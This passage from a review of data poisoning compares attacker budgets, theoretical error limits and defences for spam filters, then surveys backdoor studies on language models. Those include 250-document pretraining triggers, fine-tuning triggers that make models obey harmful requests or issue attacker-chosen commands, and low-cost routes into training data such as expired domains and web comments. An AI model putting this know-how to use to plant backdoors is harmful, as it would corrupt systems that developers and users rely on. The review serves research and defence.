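| Poison as a share of all training data | Strength needed, linear classifier | Strength needed, with feature learning |
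| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 17.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.1% | 56 | 8.9 |
| 0.01% | 177 | 15.8 |

In both cases, the attack barely affects clean accuracy when f is small, because the loss of accuracy grows only with f². The upper limit on the attack's success is also the same, about 98.5% in this example. Feature learning doesn't raise this limit, but it lets the attacker approach it with a far less conspicuous trigger, so anyone who judges the risk with a linear model will overestimate how conspicuous the trigger must be.

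The theory assumes that the neuron has found the best possible direction for detecting the trigger, but trained neurons got 60% to 95% of the way there. Most of the experiments used artificial points, some drawn from bell-shaped distributions fitted to image collections. With points modelled on handwritten digits and f at 1%, a trigger of the same strength succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% of the time without it.

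None of the experiments used text, where trigger strength has no obvious unit. Word count is one candidate, and Dai and Chen's results allow a rough check. A 15-word trigger in 50 reviews did almost as well as a 5-word trigger in 100, so tripling the length nearly made up for halving the number of poisoned reviews. Even under the linear law, a trigger only 1.4 times as strong should have been enough. Either word count is a poor measure of strength, or strengthening the trigger helps the attacker less in film reviews than the theory suggests.

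## Limits on the damage a given fraction can cause

An experiment shows what one attack did to one learning algorithm. It can't show how much error an attacker with a given budget could force on the best possible algorithm. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, answered that question for an attacker who can write both spam and ham labels. With a budget of α, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below

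α / (1 − α)

on every kind of data. The limit is 1.01% for a budget of 1% and 11.1% for a budget of 10%. It equals m/n, the number of poisoned examples for each clean one.

### Two rules that the data cannot separate

In Kearns and Li's model, each training example comes from the attacker with probability α, and the attacker knows the true rule, the distribution of the data and everything the algorithm has computed so far. The attacker replaces a random subset of the examples, so the rest are still a fair sample of clean data. The result therefore also applies to an attacker who adds examples, as a spammer does.

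Diochnos (2026) gives a short version of the proof in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. In terms of spam, the proof compares two rules that differ only on invoices from unknown senders. Rule A classifies these invoices as ham, and rule B classifies them as spam. Suppose these invoices make up 11.1% of clean mail and the attacker has a 10% budget. A training set of 10,000 emails then has 1,000 from the attacker and 9,000 clean ones, including 1,000 genuine invoices.

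- If rule A is true, the genuine invoices carry the label "ham", and the attacker adds 1,000 invoices labelled "spam".
- If rule B is true, the genuine invoices carry the label "spam", and the attacker adds 1,000 labelled "ham".

The training set looks the same in both cases. However the filter labels invoices, it is wrong in one case and misclassifies 11.1% of clean mail. More data doesn't help, because the two labels stay equally common among invoices. In general, if invoices make up a share p of clean mail, the labels balance when (1 − α)p = α, so p = α / (1 − α).

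The proof assumes that the filter treats all invoices alike. A filter that tossed a coin for each invoice would be wrong about only half of them in either case, so its error would be 5.6% instead of 11.1%. Kearns and Li write that their results also hold for such randomised rules, but this result needs a correction. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* presents an algorithm that uses random choices to tolerate slightly more poison than Kearns and Li's limit. Halving the error also explains why *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), an overview of the field, gives a weaker limit. For a target error of ε, it puts the largest tolerable share of poison at 2ε / (1 + 2ε), compared with Kearns and Li's ε / (1 + ε).

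The attacker's power comes from choosing which labels to flip. Diochnos shows that if the emails are selected at random and the attacker only decides whether to flip each label, an algorithm can still reach any accuracy with enough data. By his formula, a 10% rate requires about 1.6 times as many examples as learning without noise. But an attacker who picks which labels to flip can force an error of almost 2α on an algorithm that looks for the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The factor of two arises because each flip removes a correct label and adds a wrong one.

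### When every poisoned label is "spam"

The two cases look alike only if the attacker can write ham labels. If rule B is true, the attacker has to supply 1,000 invoices labelled "ham", which an attacker limited to the spam class can't do. If the attacker is limited in this way and all the clean labels are correct, a single ham-labelled invoice proves that rule A is true, however many spam-labelled invoices the attacker adds.

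A filter that uses this fact can go wrong only if the clean data contain no invoices. If invoices make up a fraction p of clean mail, the chance that n clean emails include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 clean emails and p = 0.1%, that is about 1 in 22,000.

This adaptation is not in Kearns and Li's paper, but it extends to any finite list of k candidate rules that includes the true one:

1. Discard every rule that would block an email labelled "ham". The true rule always survives.
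2. Block a new message if any surviving rule would block it.

The resulting filter catches all spam, because the true rule is among the survivors. It may block some ham, but a rule that would block much ham is unlikely to survive many ham examples. With (k/ε) ln(k/δ) ham emails, the filter blocks at most a fraction ε of ham, with probability at least 1 − δ. The budget α doesn't appear in this formula, so even an attacker who wrote most of the training set couldn't prevent the filter from learning.

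However, the amount of ham required grows quickly with the number of candidate rules. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, choosing between two rules takes 738 ham emails, while choosing among 1,000 takes about 990,000. A filter that weighs thousands of words chooses among far more than 1,000 rules. This helps explain how the dictionary attack could do so much harm with spam labels alone, since many of the words it poisoned appeared in few ham emails or none.

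Published work on one-sided errors suggests the same conclusion, but it mostly concerns random mislabelling. Diochnos describes a model in which ham and spam have separate probabilities of being mislabelled. The usual condition for learning is that the two probabilities add up to less than 1, so if spam is never mislabelled, learning is still possible in principle even when almost all of the ham is labelled as spam.

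Kearns and Li also have a one-class theorem, but it restricts the learner, rather than the attacker, to examples of one class. When the rule to be learned requires every feature on some list to be present, and the list is drawn from n features, such a learner tolerates a poisoned share of less than ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error. With 100 features and a target error of 10%, that is about 0.1%. A spam filter trained only on reported spam would therefore lose the protection that clean ham provides.

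#### Wrong labels and overlapping classes

Real ham labels are sometimes wrong, so a single one proves little. Suppose that users mislabel a share ν of both ham and spam at random. A few ham-labelled invoices among many spam-labelled ones could then be spam that users mislabelled, or genuine ham that the attacker has swamped. By exploiting this doubt, the attacker can force an error of

α / (1 − α) × ν / (1 − 2ν).

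With a 10% budget and 5% of clean labels wrong, this is 0.62%.

Overlapping classes help the attacker more. One person may want an invoice reminder that another considers spam, so both labels can be correct. Consider two ways in which the same training set of 10,000 emails could arise:

- **With an attack.** The 9,000 clean emails include 474 invoices, all of them ham. The attacker adds 1,000 invoices labelled "spam".
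- **Without an attack.** All 10,000 emails are clean and include 1,474 invoices. The recipients regard 1,000 of these as spam and 474 as ham.

In the first case, a filter that blocks invoices loses 5.3% of clean mail. In the second, a filter that delivers them makes 526 more mistakes than necessary, which is also 5.3%. The same reasoning gives α / (2 − α) for any budget α, about half of Kearns and Li's limit.

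The table shows the error that each attacker can force on deterministic filters with the worst possible data. Where classes overlap, it counts only errors beyond those of the best possible rule.

| Attacker and clean data | α = 1% | α = 3% | α = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds either label, clean labels correct | 1.01% | 3.09% | 11.1% |
| Adds only "spam", clean labels correct, unlimited data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
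| Adds only "spam", 5% of clean labels wrong | 0.06% | 0.17% | 0.62% |
| Adds only "spam", classes overlap | 0.50% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| Flips labels of their choice | almost 2% | almost 6% | almost 20% |

### Why practical learners do worse

Even the best possible algorithm cannot guarantee an error below these figures. Kearns and Li also prove that if the candidate rules include the true one and there is enough data, a rule that nearly minimizes disagreements with the training labels has an error of at most about 4α.

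Finding such a rule may take far too long. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, note that a brute-force search keeps the error in proportion to the budget, but fast algorithms may not. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they construct learning problems that a fast algorithm can solve when the examples the attacker corrupts are chosen at random. If the attacker chooses them, no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy, and the attacker may need only a hundredth of the budget. The problems are artificial, but they show that a practical learner can do far worse than the limit for an ideal one.

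Practical algorithms usually avoid the search by minimising a loss, which measures how wrong the model is about each example. A common choice for a linear classifier is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − ys), where s is the message's score and y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A message on the boundary has a loss of 1, while one that the model puts on the wrong side with a score of 9 has a loss of 10. The algorithm may therefore accept small losses on several clean messages, even if it misclassifies them, to avoid a large loss on one poisoned message.

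### Optimised attacks on linear models and small networks

Koh and colleagues designed attacks on a classifier of this kind, a linear support vector machine. Their main experiments used 4,137 training emails from Enron and 25,000 IMDB film reviews. They measure poison as a percentage of the clean data, so their 3% is an α of 2.9% and the corresponding limit is exactly 3%.

About 124 poisoned emails raised the test error on Enron from 3% to 24%, and 750 poisoned reviews raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 29%. These increases of 21 and 17 percentage points are seven times and nearly six times the limit.

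The attacks also had to get past a defender who used any of five detection methods to discard the 5% of each class that looked most unusual. Two of the attacks first search for a "decoy" model that makes many errors on the test set but still fits the clean training data fairly well. They then search for poison that leads the learning algorithm towards the decoy without triggering the detectors. Placing the poisoned examples close together makes each one look less unusual, because it has similar neighbours.

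Koh and colleagues prove that copies of two poisoned examples, one from each class, can reproduce any attack on this type of classifier. The proof allows fractional copies and treats the detector's cut-offs as fixed. Their attacks use both labels, so the 24% doesn't measure the damage a spammer limited to one class could do.

The attacker also knew the clean training data, the learning procedure and the test set. When Koh and colleagues hid the test emails from the attacker, their strongest attack still raised the error to 19.0%, compared with 23.7% when the attacker could see them. Knowing the test emails therefore accounts for only a small part of the damage. Penalising large weights, a common way to limit the influence of individual examples, sometimes made the classifier more vulnerable because it left the model less able to fit the poisoned examples, which could then keep distorting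 it.

An earlier study, *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017), extended optimised attacks to neural networks. The attacker has to know how a small change to a poisoned example would affect the trained model. Muñoz-González and colleagues calculated this by running the training steps backwards, which avoided having to store all of them.

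They tested the method on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails that records whether each of 54 words is present. Each run used 100 training emails and up to 20 poisoned ones, which started as copies of training emails with the label flipped. At 15% poison, the error was up to 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a network with ten hidden neurons, averaged over ten random splits of the data. These figures include the errors the models made before the attack. The limit at this budget is 17.6%, so the experiment is weaker evidence than Koh and colleagues' that real learners exceed it. The budget is also above the usual 1% to 10%, and 100 emails is a very small training set.

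With 1,000 training images of handwritten digits, less than 6% poison almost doubled the error of a linear classifier. In an attack meant to make it read 8s as 3s, less than 4% poison raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%. If a tenth of the images are 8s, that adds only 3 percentage points to the overall error, so a small budget can badly damage one class without exceeding the limit for the data as a whole.

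### Why some datasets resist

Koh and colleagues' attacks were less effective on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish). Clean models had low error rates on both, 0.7% and 1.3% respectively.

How tightly each class clusters explains the difference between Dogfish and Enron better than clean error or the number of training examples per feature. When clean examples lie close to the centre of their class, a detector can discard anything far from it, which restricts the poison an attacker can use. Emails differ much more than images do in their features, here the words they contain, so a detector that keeps unusual but legitimate emails also has to let through a wider range of poison. Low clean error can't be the whole explanation, since the error on Enron was only 2.9%, and the number of training examples per feature is similar, at about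 0.9 for Dogfish and 0.8 for Enron. Koh and colleagues make the point about clustering, but using it to explain the difference between images and emails is an inference, because their experiments do not isolate its effect.

A dataset that resists 3% poison may not resist larger amounts, and a weak attack can make it look safe. With ten times as much poison on MNIST-1-7, one of Koh and colleagues' attacks raised the error by 1.1 percentage points. A version that repeatedly adjusted to the detector raised it by 7.5 points, and an older attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, designed to corrupt the detector, raised it by 39 points.

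### What a robustness certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. It covers attacks nobody has thought of, but only for the training procedure and kinds of tampering it describes.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* obtains certificates by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. The solver searches for the most damaging attack while lowering a proven upper bound on the damage. The certificate is exact when the worst attack found does as much damage as the bound allows. If the solver runs out of time first, the bound is still valid but may overstate the possible damage.

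Within a one-hour limit, the method found the exact worst case for up to 5 flipped labels among 100 artificial data points, a budget of 5%. On a regression task, it found the worst attack that changed the values of 50 of 320 patients (15.6%), each by a limited amount. These percentages match or exceed the budgets in spam research, but the datasets are tiny and the models are linear.

Each certificate also assumes fixed starting weights and a fixed order of training examples, so a victim who retrained with a different random seed would need a new certificate. The method covers attacks that alter or replace training examples, but not attacks that add them, as a spammer would. A one-class limit would be easy to include by holding the poisoned labels fixed, which would also leave the solver fewer attacks to rule out.

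Partition-based defences can handle larger models and don't need to analyse the training steps. The defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. If the content of each email determines its part, adding one poisoned email can corrupt at most one model, even if the email is 90,000 words long. Suppose 80 of 100 models vote "ham" and 20 vote "spam". The attacker would have to corrupt at least 30 models to produce a tie, so 29 poisoned emails can't change the verdict.

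The price is that each model sees little data. Even if all the models agree, the defender needs more than twice as many models as there are poisoned emails. For 10,000 clean emails, this gives:

| Budget | Poisoned emails | Models needed, if all agree | Clean emails per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10 | 21 | 476 |
| 1% | 101 | 203 | 49 |
| 5% | 526 | 1,053 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 1,111 | 2,223 | 4.5 |

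A filter trained on 49 emails would be poor, and one trained on four or five would be nearly useless. Collecting more mail doesn't help if the attacker can still poison the same percentage, because the number of poisoned emails grows too. With a million clean emails and a 1% budget, each model would still be trained on only about 49. But if the attacker could send only 101 emails in total, 203 models would be enough, and each could be trained on more than 4,900.

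## When the number of poisoned examples matters more than the percentage

A budget set as a percentage of the training data lets the attacker add more poisoned examples whenever the victim collects more clean data. That may be reasonable for a spammer, whose software can send more mail to a larger organisation. It is implausible for large language models, because developers first train them on huge amounts of web text, a stage called pretraining.

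A model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) might learn from 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One percent of that is 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents of 1,700 tokens each. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public pretraining collection. To supply 1% of the documents in that collection, an attacker would have to contribute about 15 times as many as Wikipedia does.

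### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the corpus. They planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

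The researchers pretrained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they did separate runs with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. They used three random seeds for each setup, for a total of 72 training runs.

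The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as random tokens are, and a rise of more than 50 already meant visibly damaged text. The rises in the table are approximate readings from charts published with the study by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in it.

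| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

250 documents were enough at every model size, and the backdoor was weakest in the model where they made up the largest share of the training data. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not take hold in any model. The threshold therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents. It could differ by a factor of two between models, and these experiments would not have shown it.

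The larger models in the table were also trained on more data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution from the extra clean data. The runs with half and double the data separate these two effects. At a fixed model size, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, even though the amount of clean text varied fourfold. This is direct evidence that clean data doesn't dilute the attack, but it covers a much narrower range than the 22-fold range in the table.

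### One attack at 5% and at 0.05%

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on English questions and answers, mixed with poisoned examples that contained a trigger and a German answer. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

| Whole training set | Poison needed | Budget needed (α) | What a 1% budget would supply |
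| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 examples | 50–90 | 5–9% | 10 examples |
| 10,000 examples | 50–90 | 0.5–0.9% | 100 examples |
| 100,000 examples | 50–90 | 0.05–0.09% | 1,000 examples |
| 260 billion tokens, gibberish backdoor | 250 documents | 0.00016% | 1.5 million documents |

Testing only a 1% budget would suggest that the attack fails on the smallest set and succeeds easily on the largest. For a set of about 10,000 examples, 1% is roughly the right budget, and Dai and Chen's film-review backdoor also worked with about 100 poisoned reviews out of 10,000. A budget of 1% to 10% can be realistic for a small classifier but far too high for a large corpus.

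The size of the set does have a slight effect. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results, in which N is the size of the whole set and m the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2/N)^(0.9^m).

This formula implies that a training set 100 times as large requires about five more poisoned examples, whatever the success rate. It is only a guide to the trend, because it puts the number needed for 80% success at 32 to 37, well below what the experiments took, and other formulas could fit the same data.

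They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. The model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

### Why more clean data barely helps

A likely explanation is how language models train. They learn in small steps, each on a batch of text, and usually see a document only once. Extra clean documents add more steps without making the steps on poisoned documents smaller. They would undo the backdoor only if they taught the model something different about the trigger, which ordinary text almost never contains. By contrast, a classifier that fully minimises its average error gives the poison a weight of α, so more clean data would weaken it.

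This explanation fits two other results from Souly and colleagues. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and raising it 16-fold cut the number of examples needed for the German backdoor from 90 to 20. Changing the size of the dataset had a much smaller effect. In experiments with Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, and therefore in the same step. So even the count is only an approximate measure of how much the model learns from the poison.

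Documents also vary in size and strength. Anthropic notes that an attacker who was sure of getting one web page into the training data could make it longer, much as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes used enormous emails. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that even a single training example, if strong enough, can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier.

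Clean data is a better defence when it comes after the poison. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few runs to explain the pattern. Training against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster, though a real defender might not know which behaviour to train against. After 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded less than 30% of the time.

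### Harder behaviours need more poison

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the 250 documents only made models produce gibberish, and that those models were much smaller than the leading ones, so the result doesn't show that the same number could plant a complex behaviour. Anthropic also leaves open whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

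A later pretraining experiment supports the first half of the objection. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Their backdoor makes the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then put them through several stages of clean training. After those stages, the attack with 250 poisoned documents never succeeded at any model size.

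A budget of 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 documents, did work. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model issued the command in 51% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts. Clean training did not remove this backdoor, since the 93% figure barely changed between the first and last stages of that training. With the other trigger, the model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of test prompts.

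Hu and colleagues' documents are shorter, averaging about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. But even with 2,500 of the shorter documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts in the configurations tested. The more complex behaviour probably needs more poison, although some of the gap may come from the later clean training, which the gibberish models did not undergo.

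These runs can't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters for such behaviours. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, each from a single run. Results varied widely even between runs that differed only in random seed.

Fine-tuning gives clearer evidence. Across 161 runs on a similar task, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. Larger models may even need fewer poisoned examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which trained small add-ons to existing models, a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion.

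#### A test without a trigger

The count may also matter when an attacker wants to shift a narrow opinion without a trigger. Graf and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of five models with text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring that company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

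Graf and colleagues set the amount of poison as a percentage of tokens. The larger models trained on more text, at about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage meant more poison. Readers can therefore compare models that received similar amounts of poison at very different percentages, although Graf and colleagues do not make this comparison.

| Parameters | Share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
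| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

In these results, the amount of poison predicts the effect better than the percentage does. The first two rows differ tenfold in the percentage of poison but have nearly the same amount, and their shifts are close. The same is true of the last two rows, though the shifts in the middle pair are further apart. At a fixed 0.001% poison, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the effect, reducing the shift in the largest model to about 2 or 3 points.

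### Broad damage is different

No one has shown that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough to make a model worse at everything, since such an attack has to outweigh the clean data. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiments did not have this effect, because the output stayed fluent without the trigger.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured broad damage directly. They pretrained language models with varying amounts of random poison and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of unpoisoned models. They used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed

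Δ = C × α^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained.

Their theory explains why small amounts of poison might do very little broad damage. If the poison changes the training objective smoothly, it moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to α. The clean model's parameters minimize the error, so small moves in any direction barely increase it, and the damage grows only with α². A fixed amount of poison in a corpus ten times as large would then do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare but influential examples in the data. But any positive exponent means the damage shrinks as the poisoned share does, provided C and a stay the same.

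The experiments don't prove that the share matters more than the count. Each poisoned model had as much data as its clean counterpart, so doubling the share also doubled the count. The formula also can't predict the damage to a much larger model, because C and a change with model size. There is still a theoretical reason to expect the share to matter, since the error an attacker can force on the best possible algorithm shrinks as α shrinks.

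### The price of a place in the training data

An attacker who needs only 250 documents still has to get them into the training data. Anthropic considers this the attacker's main constraint, more than the number of documents.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates what it would cost an attacker to gain access to large image datasets. LAION-400M and COYO-700M contain captions and web addresses but not the images, which each user has to download. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains can replace the images that later users download, but not the captions.

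The $60 mentioned earlier pays for a year's control of at least 0.01% of either collection, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. For $1,000, an attacker can control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M.

These shares are far below 1%, but a narrow attack needs an even smaller share. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model give a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. A second attack, which made a filter treat a chosen image as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The replaced images needed suitable captions, and all came from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total.

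They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. The maintainers of six collections, including LAION-400M, have since published digital fingerprints of the images, which prevent this attack for users who check them. The $60 price therefore dates from 2023 and applies to images, not text.

For text, Carlini and colleagues examined Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of itself twice a month. A malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy even if editors soon remove it from the site. They estimated from the timing of past copies that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. They acknowledge that Wikipedia's editing limits and bans would probably keep an attacker well below that figure, so it is best read as an upper estimate. Even 6.5% of Wikipedia would be only about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3, but that is still several hundred thousand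 articles.

Graf and colleagues studied poisoning through comments on ordinary web pages, a route that doesn't depend on one website. They simulated the comments instead of posting them. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of the pages with preserved comments passed the filters that remove unsuitable or low-quality text. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data.

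At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who avoided such pages would need about 6,300 successful posts.

Both numbers probably understate the work needed to repeat the gibberish attack. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain far less poisoned text than 250 of those documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed the gibberish, but about two thirds of the planted claims about companies survived.

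## How the assumed budget changes risk estimates and defences

Defenders who underestimate the attacker's budget, or test only one poisoning percentage, may rely on a defence that fails when the attacker adds more poisoned data. Overestimating the budget will make them worry about attacks that nobody could carry out.

### Too much and too little

Researchers often overestimate the attacker's budget in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and send a central server only their changes to the model. The budget here is the share of devices that the attacker controls. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), leading papers on attacks assumed a share of up to 25%, and papers on defences assumed up to 50%. Its own experiments use at most 1%, because breaking into devices and running them as a network is expensive.

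An attacker who controls a large share of the devices may still fail, because the server usually picks only a small random sample of them for each training round. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attack that needs four hostile devices in the same round, when the server picks 10 out of 100. The attacker must control about 70 devices to have a 99% chance of that. Many papers avoid the problem by placing a fixed number of hostile devices in every round.

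Chen and colleagues tested backdoors with 1% to 10% hostile devices, chosen at random. Attacks that had looked strong on almost every dataset now failed on some, though several still succeeded on film reviews and news articles. Their realistic setting also included uneven data and unreliable connections, so the smaller budget may explain only part of the change.

The opposite error is to test a defence at too small a budget. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) found that a dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s resisted existing attacks at 3% poison without any defence, so even a useless defence would have passed a test at that level. The researchers had to raise the budget to 10% to see any benefit from discarding unusual examples.

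Testing a defence against a weak attack can be as misleading as assuming a small budget. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) warns that many defences are tested only against attackers who choose which examples to poison at random or by simple rules. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 backdoor defences and found that the vast majority had been tested only against attacks with false labels. A defence that looks for wrong labels could do well in those tests and still miss poison with correct labels.

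Some defences take the assumed budget as a setting. TRIM, a defence for models that predict a number, repeatedly fits the model to the training examples with the smallest prediction errors and leaves out the rest. The defender must choose how many to leave out. If that number is too low, poison stays in, and if it is too high, the defence throws away clean data.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured how much TRIM and two other defences reduced the model's error at different budgets. When the poison was designed only for maximum damage, some defences reduced the error at low budgets, such as below 15%, but increased it at higher ones. Most defences increased the error on balance when the poison was at its stealthiest.

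### Plotting damage against the budget

To avoid depending on one assumed budget, Biggio and Roli recommend a "security evaluation curve", which plots a model's performance against attack strength. They illustrate it with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate without an attack, but its accuracy falls faster as the attack grows, so the curves cross. Which classifier is better depends on how strong an attack the defender expects.

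The curve also shows where damage begins and where extra poison stops adding to it. The curve may not rise steadily. In Chen and colleagues' tests on shopping records, one backdoor succeeded often at one budget but not at neighbouring ones. At that budget, the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would notice. They recommend reporting an attack's average success late in training, how much that success varies, and the loss of ordinary accuracy.

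Each point on a measured curve comes from the best attack that someone has tried, so the worst possible damage may be higher. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) uses a solver to search for the most damaging attack on logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, and to compute an upper limit on the damage. The attacker adds a fixed number of examples with labels set in advance, as a one-class attacker would, and chooses their content to do the most damage. The method gives much tighter limits than the standard formulation, but proving that an attack is the worst possible remains difficult.

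Averages can also hide the inputs most at risk. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* proposes a way to estimate the minimum poison needed for each input using only a clean model, without running an attack. A defender could use this to find the emails that a small-budget attack is most likely to affect.

### Two attacks on one spam filter

*Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that calculates how many poisoned examples it takes to change a classifier's prediction for each training example. One case study used a logistic regression spam filter trained on 400 emails, 157 of them spam.

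The attack picks a spam email that the filter catches and adds an artificial example roughly halfway between it and the nearest legitimate email. It then retrains the filter and repeats until the filter accepts the chosen email. Other spam gets through as a side effect. Ma and colleagues compared two choices of target:

| | Email 40 | Email 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned examples | 51 | 29 |
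| Poison as a percentage of the clean emails | 12.75% | 7.25% |
| Budget (α) | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| Poison as a share of the legitimate class | 17.3% | 10.7% |
| Fall in the share of spam caught | 9 points | 7 points |
| Extra spam emails missed | 14 | about 11 |

Neither attack could finish within a 5% limit, and only the attack on email 80 could finish within 10%. It did most of the damage of the larger attack, on email 40, which would get about three more spam emails through but need 22 more poisoned examples. An attacker who pays for each example, or worries about attracting attention, would probably prefer email 80.

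Ma and colleagues also warn of a "boiling-frog" attack, in which the attacker makes a series of small changes over time. The budget therefore has to cover all the poison still in the training set, not just the latest batch.

The percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for real mail. The poisoned examples were lists of word statistics, and an attacker would have to write emails that produced those statistics. They also had to be labelled as ham, so an attacker who can only add spam couldn't use them. The missed and caught spam add up to 157, so the damage was measured on the training emails, not new ones.

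### What an attack costs and earns

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) values an attack on software as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and writing the exploit. For poisoning, the calculation also needs the cost of each example and the risk of detection. With m poisoned examples, a simple version is

expected profit = (1 − d) × G − c × m − F.

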